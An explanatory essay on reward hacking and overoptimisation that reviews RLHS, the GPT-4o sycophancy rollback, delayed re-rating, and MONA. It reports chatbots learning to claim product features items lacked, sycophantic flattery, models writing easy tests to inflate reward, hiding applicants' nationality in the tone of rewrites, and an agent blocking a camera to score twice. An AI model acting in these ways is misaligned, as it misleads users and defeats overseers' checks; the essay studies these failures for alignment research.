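An optimiser can also limit itself by choosing at random from the highest-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Skalse and colleagues list this method, called a quantilizer, among the possible alternatives to maximising reward. In the first example of this section, where errors are normal and independent, choosing at random from the top 10% gives an average Y of 1.24. Taking the best of 100 gives 1.77, and the best of 10,000 gives 2.72. A school that chose at random from the top 10% would therefore, for no benefit, lose 30% of the gain from taking the best of 100, or more than half of the gain from taking the best of 10,000.

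If one programme in a thousand has leaked test questions, the comparison reverses. Choosing the highest scorer of 10,000 gives an average Y of zero, whereas choosing at random from the top 10% gives about 1.74, however long the list is. Even if every programme with leaked questions is in the top 10%, they make up only 1% of that group. In general, any kind of option can be at most ten times as common in the top tenth as in the full list. If the programmes with leaked questions did terrible harm, with a Y of −20, the average for a random choice from the top 10% would fall by only about 0.2.

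This protection weakens if the optimiser repeats the selection, using each result as the new reference policy. Each round of choosing from the top half can at most double how common a rare behaviour is, so ten rounds could make it up to 1,024 times as common. The optimiser should therefore keep measuring its distance from the original reference policy.

The right limit depends on what would happen if the proxy failed. A shop testing discount emails can try a wide range of them, because a bad choice does little harm and the shop can reverse it. A school has more reason to stop early, because it can't undo years of a pupil's schooling. In the delay example, stopping at d = 1 gives up only a quarter of the greatest possible value. The optimiser could stay there for four months, check whether the value is 1.5, and then decide whether to go further.

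## Human ratings given before the consequences are known

The value of a chatbot's advice on which television to buy or how to handle a dispute at work depends on how things turn out (Y). The chatbot's developers usually have only the user's rating of the answer (S), which arrives within seconds.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method described earlier of training a language model against a reward model that predicts people's ratings. Developers usually collect those ratings by asking people to compare two answers. If r(a) is the reward model's score for answer a, the usual assumption is

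P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

so an answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of comparisons. The reward model may predict people's preferences badly, which is how overoptimisation arises in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. But even a perfect reward model would predict only what people think of advice before they have acted on it.

That makes the rating partly a forecast. A CD4 count may mislead a doctor, but it measures something in the patient's blood, whereas a rating of advice depends on what the user expects to happen, and those expectations come largely from the answer itself. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic. Surrogacy fails because, among users who give five stars, those who got accurate answers will do better than those who were misled.

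### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing an answer, A. Let w be a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. In simplified notation,

foresight value = Σ b(w | A) × E[Y | w, A]

hindsight value = Σ p(w) × E[Y | w, A].

Here b is the probability that the user assigns to w after reading the answer, and p is the probability that a simulator assigns to w without being given the answer. In both formulas, the answer affects Y by changing what the user does. In the foresight value, it also changes the probabilities.

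Suppose a customer gains 1 from buying a television with 8K resolution, loses 1 from buying one without it, and gets 0 from buying nothing. The only television in the shop lacks 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K, the customer is 95% sure of it and buys. The foresight value is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, while the hindsight value is −1 if the simulator is right. Training on ratings given at the checkout therefore rewards the false claim, whereas training on ratings given after the television arrives penalizes it.

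Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model simulates what the user does next and what comes of it, and the rater sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating. The outcome is simulated because it would be unethical to let people follow dangerous advice to collect better ratings.

### A simulated shop

They tested the idea in a simulated shop. Each customer needs a product with a particular feature and can choose among three items or buy nothing. The chatbot has a table of every item's price and eight features, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. The true outcome depends on what the customer buys:

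| Customer's choice | Utility (Y) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| An item without the required feature | −1 |
| An item with the required feature | Lowest price of any item with the feature ÷ price paid |

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customer, simulate the outcome and pick which of two chatbots had given better service. They used 10,000 of these comparisons to train for each task.

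The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons. PPO trains a reward model and uses it to score new answers as the chatbot improves.

| Training | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

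When the chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while utility fell. By the end of PPO training, at least 71% of customers must have bought an item without the feature they needed, because no other choice gives a negative utility. They would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbots had learned to claim features the items lacked and to play down bad news.

With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together. A utility of 0.18 still looks low on a scale up to 1, but even a perfect chatbot would have averaged less than 1 because some shops stocked nothing suitable.

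Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when it recommended restaurants and online courses. Training in the shop also affected unrelated tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with simulated hindsight.

### Real people in the shop

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online, and each used one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots in one of ten shopping scenarios. They chose from preset questions, received answers the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided what to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

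| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer comparing them on those ratings alone would have had no reason to prefer either. The first rating had no detectable correlation with utility among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but it did correlate with utility among people who used the other one. Training on the rating appears to have made it a worse measure of utility, which is a Goodhart effect.

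The differences in utility and second ratings are far too large to be due to chance. But the participants weren't spending their own money, and they learned the outcome from a screen a few minutes later. The shop also makes false claims unusually profitable, because customers can't check them. A real customer could read the specifications, and a real shop that misled people would eventually get a bad reputation.

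### Errors that the chatbot can't influence

A simulator's forecasts will sometimes be wrong, as people's are. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors do less harm because it doesn't read the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting that answer.

In the television example, suppose the simulator is wrong about 8K resolution 20% of the time. The false claim's average reward is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, while the honest answer's is 0. Honesty is the better strategy unless the simulator is wrong more than half the time. Under immediate feedback, the false claim has the higher expected reward once the customer is more than 50% sure of it, and the chatbot can make the customer surer by sounding more confident.

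The researchers tested the claim by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own, less accurate model. With PPO, this lowered utility from 0.18 to 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance. Utility under immediate feedback was −0.71. The result supports the argument, but only for one fairly simple shop, where a table of features determines whether a purchase succeeded. A harder test would be to add known amounts of error to the simulator and find when the benefit disappears.

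The type of error also matters, because a chatbot can exploit systematic errors without changing them but can't exploit random ones, which it can't predict. For example, if the simulator treats every unspecified feature as present, training will favour a chatbot that recommends items with incomplete descriptions, and each of those sales will count as a success.

The simulated customer is another possible weakness, because a chatbot may learn what sways a language model instead of what helps people. Liang and colleagues compared the model's preferences with those of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten. If the true rate of agreement were 75%, that would still happen about 6% of the time. The scenarios also came from the training data, so the check doesn't show whether people would still agree with the model after a chatbot had been optimised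 against it. The study with 200 people is better evidence, since real customers also did better with the chatbot trained on simulated ones.

A simulated outcome is also a proxy, and it can omit relevant information. In the main experiments, customers learned only about the item they had bought. The chatbot told one customer, who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, that the only suitable model cost $950, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model, which met the requirement, and so saw nothing wrong in hindsight. Showing customers the full table afterwards would reveal the cheaper model, but people seldom get that much information in real life.

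The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Suppose Y is a sum of rewards between 0 and 1, with a discount factor γ. Liang and colleagues prove that comparing two policies by their results up to step N gives an error of at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and the simulation covers 50 steps, the error is at most 0.05 out of a maximum possible total of 10. If γ is 0.99, the error could be as large as 60 out of 100. A short simulation is therefore reliable only when later consequences matter little, which is seldom true of advice about a career or a chronic illness.

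### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy.

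The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and didn't report how much each change contributed.

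The company had several chances to notice the problem before the launch:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None existed in the launch process |

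OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, the same kind of immediate reaction that training had just rewarded. A school would make the same mistake if it taught test tricks and then evaluated the programme with another multiple-choice test. The testers' impressions were vague, but training had not optimised for them.

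Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early and give hands-on testing more weight. It also said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. A shorter account from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither account explains how OpenAI would measure this satisfaction.

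OpenAI later wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users get done what they came to do, and that it also tracks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly.

Return visits take longer to observe than a thumbs-up, but measuring them might not have prevented the April mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing the New York Times, reports that a version of the update did best in A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. If that is right, users came back for behaviour that OpenAI later had to remove.

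The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that researchers from OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month in autumn 2024 to study how ChatGPT affected their emotional well-being. A month is too long to wait before every small update, but researchers could use such a study to learn which early signals are associated with later harm.

### Asking again two days later

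A simpler way to get hindsight is to ask real users again, as does the browser extension built in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The extension asks for a rating after a conversation about a subject such as shopping, travel or homework. When the user later opens an email that closely matches the conversation, the extension shows the old answer and asks whether the user would now rate it differently.

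Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

| Rating | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

On every measure, most changes were for the worse, which fits the idea that first ratings are too generous. But only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five independent measures, chance would produce at least one significant result 23% of the time. A few of the eight users could also account for most of the changes. A matching email doesn't prove that the person had acted on the advice, either.

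The interviews show more clearly what changes people's minds. One participant, an estate agent, had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently passed it on to colleagues. One of them told her the policy had been repealed. She confirmed this elsewhere and lowered her rating. If the colleague had said nothing, her second rating would probably have been as high as her first.

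Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected the ratings but didn't train a model on them. A developer could train on such ratings by asking a random sample of users to rate answers twice, two days apart. Suppose flattering answers average 4.6 the first time and 3.9 the second, while plain ones average 4.2 both times. Training on the second ratings would favour the plain answers, but it would still reward any false claim that users don't recognise as false within two days.

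### Approving steps instead of outcomes

Ratings based on outcomes have a further problem when a model acts over several steps, because an early step can corrupt the measurement of the outcome. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps outcomes out of the judgement, the opposite of rating in hindsight.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its immediate reward and the discounted rewards that follow. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, leaves out the later rewards and at step t maximises only

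R_t + approval_t.

An overseer's approval of an action is an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing what it leads to. It serves as a value function, but is based on the overseer's judgement instead of results. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

In the code-writing experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A second language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's reward is mainly the share of those tests it passes, and this reward has ten times the weight of the score for the tests.

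Suppose the task is to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. With thorough tests, the model's program passes six out of ten, so the total reward is 0.1 for writing the tests plus 0.6 for passing them, or 0.7. If all ten tests use triangles with three different sides, every test is still correct, but a program that always answers "no" passes them all, and the total rises to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the extra 0.4 to the test-writing step, which encourages easy tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step receives 0.1 in both cases.

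The experiment turned out much as this arithmetic suggests. In ten training runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning got higher rewards than MONA, but its programs did badly on separate tests that the model hadn't written. MONA produced better programs from the same feedback. Unusually, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected the training in subtle ways.

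In a second experiment, which is directly relevant to simulated hindsight, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewrite, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this. But when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model would make from the rewritten text, the model again hid nationality in the rewrite.

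Farquhar and colleagues cite this result as a reason to prefer foresight to RLHS's hindsight, but the two methods address different failures. MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its high rating in a single step, and MONA's overseer can be misled as easily as any other rater. Simulated hindsight can expose a flattering answer that leads to a bad purchase, but it gives an agent that acts over many steps a reason to influence the simulated result. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with better ways of judging single steps.

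The overseer's judgement also has to be good enough to learn from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests this in a small simulated world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice if it first blocks a camera. In the original experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning led to this cheating 91.5% of the time. MONA with a perfect overseer eliminated it and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best version also produced no cheating, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. It had probably learned too little to do the task or to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe.

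Even full training with MONA does not give an agent foresight that the overseer lacks. In the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to experts but proved to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

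The method can still surpass its overseer to some extent. If approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent picks the best action assuming the expert will take over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that its expected reward is then at least as high as the expert's. If approval were a perfect estimate of value under the best policy, the agent would lose no performance. Whether the loss is acceptable in practice therefore depends on how often good plans look bad to the person judging them, and how much worse it would be to let through bad plans that look good. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and advised against using MONA on the models of the time.
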